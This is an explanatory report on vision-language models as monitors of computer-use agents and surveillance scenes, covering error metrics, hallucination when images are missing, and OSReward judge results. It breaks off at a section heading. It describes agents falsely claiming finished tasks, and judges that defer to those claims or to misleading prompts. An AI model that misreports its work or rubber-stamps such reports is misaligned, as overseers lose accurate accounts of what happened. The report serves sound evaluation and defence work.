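# Can vision-language models be trusted as monitors of screens and scenes?

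## What a vision-language monitor does and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. A user can give it a screenshot and ask whether an order went through, or give it camera footage and ask whether people are fighting. A model used this way is a monitor, because it reports or rules on what another system or a camera shows. Monitors are appealing mainly because they save human labour. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such monitors, required roughly 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 recorded attempts by AI agents to operate a computer. Training an agent can require millions of such rulings.

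### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, which is a much smaller network, converts those lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches and the words of the prompt as one sequence and writes the answer. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put this in one line:

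p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the question and a is the answer. Z is the set of projected patches, emb(q) is the question in the model's internal form, and f is the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts in the Qwen family of open models.

A vision-language model loses detail when it converts an image into visual tokens, the units that its language model processes. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide. In Qwen3.8 the square is 32 pixels wide, which is still larger than many checkboxes in a full-screen screenshot. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) shows how this can cause errors. In a photograph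 of a shoe with four clearly visible white stripes, the stripes span only two tokens and the model counts three. When the same photograph is enlarged fourfold, the stripes span eight tokens and the model counts four, even though enlarging the photograph adds no information.

Some models split large images into tiles and encode each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains that patches in different tiles therefore cannot influence each other inside the encoder. Only the language model combines information from different tiles.

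This design does not ensure that the answer comes from the picture. One of Lee and colleagues' systems scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions about images, and 42.3% when the images were removed. Random guessing would score 12.2%.

### Three jobs, and two moments to do them

One job of a vision-language monitor is to watch a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The monitor gets the full record of one attempt, called a run here and a trajectory in papers, which includes the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The paper's monitor, the Universal Verifier, checked the agent's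 notes against the screenshots and took off a point because the agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

VLMs can also monitor physical scenes. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) gave four small VLMs real-world clips of either a fight or ordinary activity. Each VLM wrote a short description of each clip, and a separate text model matched the description to a label.

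The third job is judging a visual output, such as a generated image, a chart or a rendered web page. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tests a simple version, in which the model classifies a portrait as a photograph or AI-generated.

Any of these can happen during the event or after it. A monitor that gives a verdict or score afterwards is a judge. It has the whole record, including the ending, and doesn't have to decide quickly. An alarm has to come while somebody can still act on it, so it must be based only on what has happened so far. If an agent deletes the wrong folder at step 12, a correct verdict at step 40 comes too late to prevent the deletion.

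Surveillance benchmarks can blur the difference between judging a finished clip and raising an alarm as events unfold. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 frames evenly across each longer video, so the models saw the aftermath before they answered, even though the intended use is an alarm. Speed is also a problem. The smallest models in that study, before any extra training, took between 2.4 and 15.2 seconds per clip. *Cerberus* (2025) measured 8.48 seconds for a mid-size VLM, nearly twenty times as long as a lighter model, and described real-time use of the VLM as impractical.

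### The error table

As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at various tasks, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail, and a judge rules on each.

| | Judge rules "success" | Judge rules "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded (60) | 54 | 6 (false alarms) |
| Run failed (40) | 12 (false acceptances) | 28 |

A false acceptance occurs when a judge calls a failed run or faulty output a success. It is a kind of miss, because the monitor did not report a fault that was there. A false alarm is a report of a fault or event that did not occur. The same table works for a camera if "fight" replaces "failure" and "nothing happened" replaces "success".

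"False positive" refers to different errors in papers on task verifiers and papers on surveillance. Verifier papers treat success as the positive class, so a false positive is a false acceptance. Rosset and colleagues use the term this way, as does *VeriCUA* (2026), which presents another verifier for computer-use agents. Surveillance papers treat the abnormal event as the positive class, so for Benschop and colleagues a false positive is a false alarm, in which the model labels ordinary footage as something else. A "5% false positive rate" therefore means that 5% of the bad cases got through in a verifier paper, but that 5% of the harmless cases set off the alarm in a surveillance paper. Anyone comparing products across the two literatures should first convert the rates to the same definition.

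Tracking only one of the two errors is also risky. Rosset and colleagues replaced the model inside an older judge, WebVoyager's, with a newer one. On their internal set of 140 runs, false acceptances fell from 45% to 10% of failed runs, but wrongful rejections rose from 24% to 44% of successful runs.

Four measures summarise such a table:

- Accuracy is the share of all rulings that are right: (54 + 28) / 100, or 82%.
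- Recall on each class is the share of that class that the judge gets right. Here it is 54/60, or 90%, on successes and 28/40, or 70%, on failures.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recalls, 80%.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance: κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected if judge and truth were unrelated but each kept its overall proportions. The judge rules "success" 66 times in 100, so p<sub>e</sub> = 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.532, and κ comes to about 0.62.

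Accuracy is the most quoted of these measures and the easiest to misread. The hard portion of OSReward holds 284 runs, about 70% of them failures. The best judge that Sun and colleagues tested on these runs reached 69.7% accuracy, the same score a program would get by printing "failure" every time. The judge also scores 69.7% on balanced accuracy, where the program would score 50%.

Kappa also allows a comparison with people. On one set of runs, the Universal Verifier agreed with human labels 88% of the time, for a kappa of 0.58. Its error rates imply that only about one run in six had succeeded, so a judge that called every run a failure would have agreed with the labels about five times in six. However, two human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57 with each other on the same runs. Whether a run succeeded is sometimes a matter of opinion, so no judge can agree perfectly with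 every annotator.

Surveillance papers often also report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how rare the event is, so a figure from a test set in which half the examples show crimes is a poor guide to precision on a real camera, where crimes are much rarer.

Some monitors can also abstain when the evidence doesn't settle the question, so their accuracy can be reported either over the cases they decide or over all cases. In an Android test environment, VeriCUA ruled on 82% of its cases and was right in 95.1% of those. Its accuracy over all cases was 90.5%. The 95.1% figure alone doesn't show a buyer what happens in the other 18% of cases.

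### Telling cases apart, and leaning

A monitor can produce a bad error table for two different reasons. It may be unable to tell good cases from bad ones, which is a lack of discriminability, or it may tell them apart fairly well but lean towards one answer whatever the evidence, which is response bias. Signal detection theory separates the two.

The theory, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models, treats the monitor as having some amount of evidence for a fault in each case, and reporting a fault whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Faulty cases produce more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two distributions overlap. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both come straight out of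 the error table:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of real faults that the monitor reports. F is the false alarm rate, the share of sound cases in which it reports a fault. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the invented judge above, H is 0.70 and F is 0.10, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.4. A positive c means that a monitor is biased against reporting faults, which makes a judge lenient.

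To give a feel for the scale: *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asked models whether two photographs show the same individual animal, matches a d′ of 0 to 50% balanced accuracy, 1 to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. (If a monitor gives the same answer every time, z runs off to infinity. The usual repair is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.)

Results for two judges on the hard portion of OSReward show why this is worth doing. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Sun and colleagues report, and d′ and c are calculated from those counts, with a failed run as the signal to detect.

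| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rulings, of 284 | 169 | 169 |
| Successes accepted, of 86 | 41 | 70 |
| Failures caught, of 198 | 128 | 99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 56.2% | 65.7% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| c | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Their accuracy is identical to the last run. Yet Haiku leans towards "failure" and throws out more than half of the good runs, while Gemini leans towards "success" and lets half of the bad ones through. Gemini is also clearly better at telling the two apart, and accuracy hides this because the test set happens to be full of failures, which rewards a judge for saying "failure". (Neither is a judge to rely on for runs this hard.)

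Surveillance provides a cleaner comparison. On the fight clips, Benschop and colleagues measured 82.25% accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL and 83.25% for VideoLLaMA 3, with false alarm rates of 24.5% and 8.5%. Their accuracy is an average over the two classes, so the models must have caught roughly 89% and 75% of the fights. That puts d′ near 2 for both, so they are about equally good at recognising a fight, but Qwen2.5-VL reports one more readily. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a missed fight is compared with a wasted call-out, which accuracy doesn't measure.

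Models can lean heavily toward one answer. In the portrait study, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 86.9% of the time and recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs, while Llama 4 Maverick judged nearly everything to be real. Their criteria were −1.10 and +1.45, respectively, and those of human age groups from the twenties to the sixties were close to zero.

A monitor's leaning towards one answer is easier to fix than a low d′, because changing the threshold cannot help a monitor tell the cases apart. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to push language models towards one answer or the other in judgements about texts. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, but d′ did so in only three. Changing the order of the answer options also moved the criterion, by 0.78 on average. The size of the effect may differ for pictures, but a leaning probably still belongs to a model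 together with its prompt, so a figure measured under one prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded.

### The comparison with eyewitnesses

Psychologists have spent decades studying a similar problem, the reliability of eyewitnesses. In 1978 the social psychologist Gary Wells divided the influences on a witness's accuracy into two groups. Estimator variables are conditions that nobody in the justice system controls, such as the light, the distance and how long the culprit was in view, so investigators can only estimate how much they reduced accuracy. System variables are procedures that investigators control, such as the wording of the questions, the make-up of the lineup, whether the officer running it knows who the suspect is, and whether anyone immediately records the witness's confidence. Wells argued for concentrating research on system variables because those findings can be used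 to prevent mistakes.

Both groups affect discriminability (d′), which is how well witnesses tell the guilty from the innocent. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) reanalysed a laboratory study with 6,230 participants and simulated viewing distances from 10 to 210 feet. Witnesses did better up close. Lineup format, which the police can change at no cost, also affected performance. d′ was 1.96 when witnesses saw all the faces at once and 1.69 when they saw one face at a time. In real Houston police lineups, the estimated gap was wider (2.93 against 2.03).

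The distinction between estimator and system variables also applies to monitors, though some variables change category. Fog in front of a camera is an estimator variable, and so is a website that shows its error message for half a second. The prompt, the selection of screenshots and the request for a confidence figure are system variables. Things that a detective would have to accept as given are very often system variables too, because whoever installs the monitor can usually raise the camera's resolution, take screenshots more often or enlarge the picture.

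A model differs from a witness in several ways, mostly to the model's advantage. It can look again at the same image, while a witness cannot see the event again. Correcting the miscounted shoe, for example, needed only a closer crop of the same photograph.

An operator can also rerun a model without the first run affecting the second. Human witnesses differ in this respect, and Wixted and Mickes repeat the advice to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, because the test itself can alter the memory. Rerunning a model can help identify unreliable verdicts. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judges on the same runs, with some randomness in the sampling, 6 to 9% of the verdicts flipped. Verdicts that flip are less trustworthy, but a verdict that never flips can still be wrong every time.

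A model's memory of an image also does not fade, since the pixels stay the same. However, when a model zooms in on a detail late in a long exchange, it has to match the close-up to the original picture, and the AllSpark Team found that the text in between weakens the match. After about 4,000 tokens of text, the close-up resembled its own place in the original no more than an unrelated patch would. Supplying the full picture again with the close-up largely avoids the problem.

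The remaining difference between a human witness and a VLM puts the model at a disadvantage. A witness normally sees the event before hearing any questions, and a careful interviewer asks them to describe it in their own words before asking anything specific. Elizabeth Loftus's experiments on leading questions studied how wording affects a memory that already exists. A VLM has no earlier account of the image. In the standard design, the encoder processes the image without the question, but the language model reads the image patches and the question in a single sequence, so any suggestive wording is already present when the model first interprets the image.

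## Why these models report things that are not in the picture

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. It can be as small as an extra fork in the description of a dinner table, but VLMs also describe whole images that nobody sent them. Four causes matter for a monitor: expectations the model learned from text, objects that usually occur together, visual input too coarse to settle the question, and training that rewards answering over admitting that the evidence is missing. Many errors have more than one cause.

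### Learned expectations and coarse input

The language model inside a VLM has learned from text which words tend to go together, so a question about a kitchen makes "sink" a likely word in the answer, whatever the photograph shows. Training pictures add similar regularities. Keyboards usually come with mice, so a model may well report a mouse on a desk that has only a keyboard. Similarly, a model monitoring a screen might report an order confirmation after a click on "Place order" because one usually follows, and so miss the cases it is meant to catch, where no confirmation appears.

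Early measures of hallucination dealt mostly with objects. CHAIR (2018) counts how many of the objects in a caption are absent from the picture. POPE (2023) consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?", and its hardest version uses absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. HallusionBench (2024) adds optical illusions and edited images, which a model often gets wrong if it answers from memory.

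Newer open models do fairly well on POPE, where guessing scores 50%. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measured 85% to 89% for three mid-sized models. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, measured 79.5% to 88.5% for nine. But when Hong and Quan replaced the picture with a black rectangle, one of those nine models invented an answer 1.1% of the time and another did so 99.4% of the time. A good POPE score therefore gives a buyer little evidence of what a monitor will do when its picture goes missing.

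A model relies more on learned expectations when its visual input is coarse. In the shoe example, the stripes spanned too few tokens for the model to count them reliably. A model that can't count reliably still has to write some number, and it tends to choose one that is typical or suggested by the wording of the prompt.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case, in which there is no picture. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates, crowds and circuit diagrams. They sent the models only the text of each question and did not mention that the image was missing. A "mirage" is an answer that describes the missing image without expressing doubt. GPT-5 flagged answers that mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and the mirage rate is the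 share of answers it did not flag.

The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they produced mirages over 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and said a crowd had exactly 98 people. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The prompt made a large difference. Asadi and colleagues added the kind of instruction often used in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence in the data. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. An operator might add that instruction to make a monitor more careful, but when the image is missing it has the opposite effect, perhaps because it implies that there is visual evidence. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply, even in the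 consumer chat apps, which otherwise pointed out missing images more often than the programming interfaces did. The text around a monitor's screenshot usually contains something similar, such as "Here is the screen after step 12".

Asadi and colleagues then gave four of the models six standard benchmarks without the images. They summarise the results with a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

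GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (47.9%) without images. With images it scored 76.0%, so its mirage score on that test, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, is 63%. Across the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images.

The mirage score does not subtract lucky guesses, which inflates it on some tests. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-Rad, has only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of about 67%. Guessing can't explain the MMMU-Pro result, though, because it would score far below 47.9% there.

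The questions themselves evidently give away a lot. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. (It had practised on questions from the same benchmark, so this is a result about the benchmark and says little about skill at reading X-rays.)

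They also built cleaned versions of three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models could answer without the image. Only about a quarter of the questions survived. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy *with* images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The cleaning left only questions that the models had answered wrong without the image, so a score below chance suggests that they often gave the same wrong answer with it.

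When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and instructed it to guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 categories and better in five. They infer that the model is cautious when openly guessing, but otherwise constructs an image to fit the question and so exploits hints it would leave unused. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and did not examine its internals. The instruction to guess might instead have made the model reason less.

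### When the screenshot fails to load

A monitor may not receive a usable picture of the current screen. The software may drop the image from the request, the screenshot may be blank because the page has not finished rendering, or the screenshot may be from an earlier step.

If the image is missing from the request, the Mirage results suggest that the operator will often get a normal-looking report. It is harder to say which way the report will lean. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of non-existent medical image, it diagnosed diseases more often overall than it reported normal findings or refused. Phantom-0 contains no recordings of computer-use agents, but a failed run often ends with the agent saying it finished the task. An imagined screenshot would probably match that claim, which would lead to a false acceptance.

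How often a model makes things up when given a blank image varies greatly between models. The accuracies below are for ordinary pictures, and the other columns show how often the model made something up after Hong and Quan replaced the picture.

| Model | Accuracy with the real image | Invents an answer, black image | Asserts absent objects, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 14.3% |
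| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 9.7% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 37.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 54.2% |

Molmo2-4B is only about two points less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but it almost never declines to answer questions about a black rectangle. Qwen3-VL-32B nearly always declines, yet it still reports absent objects in one out of seven unrelated pictures. A stale screenshot may therefore be more dangerous for a monitor than a blank one.

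*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also found this problem. Ten models answered from invalid images 45% to 88% of the time, and additional training cut this to between 3% and 18%. The training eliminated the problem for blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved a real image of the right kind that was not the one in question. A screenshot of the right website from two steps earlier fits that description. The training also made the models decline more often when the image was valid.

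Another approach is to run a separate check before giving an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah et al., 2026) found mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models. Its detector uses a second, smaller network to measure how well the question matches the image, and withholds the answer when they don't match. This reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, although the detector misclassified about one case in six when sorting images as related, unrelated or blank.

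Ordinary code can confirm, without AI, that an image file exists, that it isn't all one colour and that its timestamp belongs to the right step. Skipping these checks creates a risk that is easy to avoid.

### Training that rewards an answer

If a test counts only correct answers, a model can gain points by guessing but not by abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that this encourages guessing, and illustrates it with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without pictures. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

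The same incentive affects questions about images. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often models answered questions from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, after OpenAI removed the images. OpenAI's o3 gave an answer 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on some tasks with an important input missing and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

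The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports about 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 54% of the time when the prompt was lenient about the answer's format, and 88.8% when it was strict, such as when it demanded only an integer. The 9% for GPT-5 may come from a different mix of prompts, so the rise from 9% to 34% is less certain than the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI attributes the GPT-5.2 result to the model giving strict formatting instructions priority over abstaining.

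This matters for monitors because they usually have to answer in a strict format. If a program accepts only "success" or "failure", the model has no valid way to report that no screenshot arrived. Allowing a third answer should help, but the 54% figure shows that it isn't enough for every model. Buyers also can't assume that a newer model has solved the problem, because the rate for OpenAI's models fell sharply and then rose again within a year.

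### A false count in the question

Rudman and colleagues gave models a good image and put the error in the prompt, whereas in the studies above the image was missing or wrong. They used LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, three open VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model first answered a neutral question, "How many [objects] are there in the image?", and the researchers kept only the images whose objects it counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe one to five more objects than there were. For an image of three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image".

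When there were two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they accepted the prompt's false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by one. Above four objects, they repeated the prompt's number increasingly often, up to 80% or 90% of the time, almost regardless of how exaggerated it was. For example, one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

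The number of objects matters partly because the models are less confident about larger counts. Rudman and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the neutral answers. With up to four objects, the models gave the true count a high probability and its neighbours a low one. From five upwards, the probability spread over neighbouring numbers, though the true count was still the top answer, so the prompt only had to change a choice that was already close. The correlation between this confidence and the model's conformity was 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision, where low confidence seems to be a small part of the explanation.

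The researchers then looked for the components responsible among the models' attention heads, small units that move information from one position in the text or image to another. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, which removes the information specific to the prompt. They ranked the heads by how often disabling them changed the answer from the false count to the true one, then disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other models.

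| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false count, normally | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Same, with random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Same, with the selected heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true count, normally | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gives the true count, with the selected heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on the neutral counting question stayed about the same or improved slightly, so disabling the heads had not made the models worse at counting or at answering in general. Disabling the same heads also reduced errors about colour. When the prompt gave a false colour, such as calling a yellow banana purple, LLaVA-OneVision followed the prompt in 99% of cases normally and 5% with the heads disabled. Janus-Pro improved less, from 85% to 45%. The colour test is important because the researchers had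 chosen the heads using the counting task, so some of the improvement in counting could have come from that selection.

Many of the attention heads are in the first layers of the language model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different vision encoders but the same language model, and the same two heads are the most influential in both. The copying therefore seems to come mainly from the language model, and a better camera or encoder would not remove it. Whether the same holds for much larger models is unknown.

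Monitors often get prompts like these. If an agent reports that it added six items to a basket, and a judge is then told to "Check the six items in the basket", the judge is in the same position as the model with the waterlilies.

### Registering the image and answering otherwise

The counting experiment shows that a model can describe an image correctly and still answer a question about it wrongly. Hong and Quan tried to measure a related problem across many ordinary questions. They took 1,000 image-question pairs, replaced each image with a black one, and examined nine open VLMs in three steps.

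The first step measures whether the black image makes any difference to how likely the model is to comment on it. Take a sentence *a* such as "The image is completely black", and let S(*a*) be its average log-probability per token. The score is the largest increase over a small set of such sentences:

LAD = max<sub>a</sub> [S(a | black image, q) − S(a | original image, q)]

A model passes if the score exceeds 1.5, which means that the sentence became about 4.5 times as likely per token. The second step measures how far the probabilities of the model's output shift when the image changes, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

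VNS = D<sub>KL</sub>(P(· | original image, q) ‖ P(· | black image, q))

The third step is to check whether the model gives an answer about the black image or declines. The results for each combination, over 9,000 cases, were as follows.

| Hong and Quan's label | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | Comments on the black image became hardly more likely | 5.6% |
| Language Shortcut | Such comments became more likely, but the output barely depended on the image | 18.6% |
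| Visual Sycophancy | Both measures responded, and the model answered anyway | 28.1% |
| Robust Refusal | Both measures responded, and the model declined | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan call the third pattern "split beliefs". As further evidence, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and it distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model. They also had two people read a sample of the responses. In 20 of the 25 Visual Sycophancy cases on which the readers agreed, the text contained no sign that anything was wrong with the image, so an operator who read only the monitor's report would not learn of the problem.

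This result shows less than the phrase "split beliefs" suggests. A black rectangle differs from a photograph in almost every pixel, so it would be surprising if a classifier could not tell them apart. As Hong and Quan say, the result doesn't show that the model contains the correct answer, or that the signal about the black image affects the output. The first score also measures relative change, so a sentence whose probability per token rises from 0.1% to 0.45% passes the threshold even though it is still very unlikely. The 28.1% also depends on the cut-off for the second score, and ranges from 14.7% to 35.8% for the alternatives Hong and Quan tried.

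Earlier versions of the paper put Visual Sycophancy at 75.9% and Robust Refusal at zero. They wrongly counted 4,299 explicit refusals as sycophancy because they compared the likelihood of the model's own response with that of a fixed refusal sentence. The model's own response is almost always more likely, even when it is itself a refusal. The corrected version revises the 75.9% figure and withdraws the claim that Visual Sycophancy dominates.

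The old rule may also have spoiled one of the paper's experiments. Hong and Quan took cases that the rule labelled as sycophancy and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its responses to the real images over its responses to black ones. Afterwards the model invented answers about black images 99.7% of the time, up from 45.8%. They take this as a sign that training on outputs doesn't change how a model uses the image. But in their main test, about two thirds of the cases with that label for this model were refusals. If the training cases were similar, the training mostly taught the model to stop refusing. GPT-5's low rate on missing charts suggests that better-chosen training can work.

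Hong and Quan's claim that larger models of the same generation fabricate more clearly holds for Llama-3.2-Vision, but not for the overall rate in the Qwen2.5-VL family. Llama-3.2-Vision invented answers about black images in 45.8% of cases at 11 billion parameters and 76.4% at 90 billion. In Qwen2.5-VL, the overall rate fell slightly with size, from 45.8% to 40.4%, while the share labelled Visual Sycophancy rose because cases moved there from Language Shortcut.

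The counting study is better evidence that a model can have the right information and still answer incorrectly. The models had counted correctly when asked a neutral question about the same picture, and disabling a few attention heads usually brought the correct count back.

### Errors of perception and errors of deference

When fixing a monitor, it is useful to distinguish errors of perception from errors of deference. In an error of perception, the model can't get the relevant detail from the image, so it answers even a neutral question incorrectly. In an error of deference, the model answers the neutral question correctly but follows text that contradicts the image.

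An operator can often tell errors of deference from errors of perception with a couple of extra calls. Suppose an agent claims to have put six items in a basket, the screenshot shows five, and the judge confirms six. The operator can ask a fresh copy of the model "How many items are in the basket?" without mentioning the agent's claim. If the answer is five, the judge had deferred to the claim, and the fix is to leave the claim out of the question. If the answer is still six, the operator can try an enlarged crop of the basket. A correct answer then indicates an error of perception, which calls for a closer crop, a higher resolution or a new screenshot.

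The two kinds overlap, since the models in the counting study deferred more when they were less sure of the count. A sharper image might therefore reduce deference too, though Rudman and colleagues did not test this. It probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because the models had already counted every image in that experiment correctly and still usually repeated the number in the prompt when there were more than four objects. Disabling the heads would address the problem more directly, but an operator who uses a commercial model through an API can only change what goes into the prompt.

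## How accurately models judge computer agents from screenshots

A judge of a computer agent's run has two kinds of evidence, the screenshots and the agent's own text. In failed runs the two often conflict, because the agent writes that it has finished while the screenshots show that it hasn't. OSReward, the benchmark from Sun and colleagues that supplied the earlier worked example of d′ and c, is the broadest test of how judges handle this conflict. It compares 27 judges on the same runs.

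### Scores on OSReward

Sun and colleagues had agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carry out tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Some runs took a dozen steps and others took 100. Three people independently read each run in full and labelled it a success or a failure. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled the rest together. The final set of 1,019 runs has 440 successes and 579 failures.

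Under the labelling rules, a run counts as a failure if the agent gives a correct answer from memory without checking it on the screen. This is stricter than many users would expect. The judges' prompt included the same rule and a warning that the agent's history might contain false claims of success.

Each judge received the task, the text of every step and the last five screenshots. The table shows six of the 27.

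| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Accuracy, hard runs | Hard failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 59.2% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 63.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 39.4% | 82.8% |
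| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 98.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, just under the 90% that Sun and colleagues treat as a working minimum for a judge used to train agents. Every judge lost 20 to 43 points on the 284 hard runs, where the average score was 52%. Even the best score on these runs only matched what a judge would get by answering "fail" every time.

The hard runs come mostly from those on which the three annotators disagreed, and the researchers deliberately raised the share of failures to 70%, so the set doesn't represent ordinary work. But such runs aren't rare, since the annotators disagreed on a quarter of everything they labelled. A buyer whose agents do varied desktop work can probably expect accuracy between the figures in the two columns.

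Across all the judges, false acceptances were three times as common as false alarms, and for the strongest judges they were about twice as common. Part of this gap arises because the set has more failures (579) than successes (440), so a judge with equal error rates on both would still make 1.3 times as many false acceptances as false alarms. The rest comes from the judges' bias towards answering "success".

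Sun and colleagues write that every judge's most common error is accepting an unfinished task as complete. Their results contradict this for GPT-5.2, which rejected about 119 successful runs and accepted only about 45 failed ones.

### False claims of success

In most of the runs that fool judges, the agent stops short of the goal and reports that it has finished. In one OSReward example, the task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent said the work was done. In another, a spreadsheet formula returned zero even though the source figures were visibly not zero, and the agent saved the file and finished.

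Agents also often fail to report that a task is impossible. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks on Windows, includes 12 impossible tasks, for example because a file is missing or a web address is dead. GPT-5.2 correctly reported this on three of the 12 in its best setting, and no other general-purpose model did so on more than two. An agent from the automation company UiPath did so on six, but it also often declared possible tasks incomplete. Li and colleagues attribute these scores to a strong tendency towards imagined success, but the scores don't directly measure how often agents falsely claim success, because an agent that runs out of steps also scores zero.

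*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected web tasks from the public and studied where agents went wrong. One agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, so it worked from a list of the page's elements. It consistently reported closing pop-up banners that it had not closed and could not identify.

A report like this can mislead a judge without being a deliberate lie. The agent's software requires the model to state at each step whether the previous goal succeeded. If the screenshot is ambiguous, or the judge doesn't examine it closely, that statement may be the most explicit evidence in the record.

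### How much the agent's text matters

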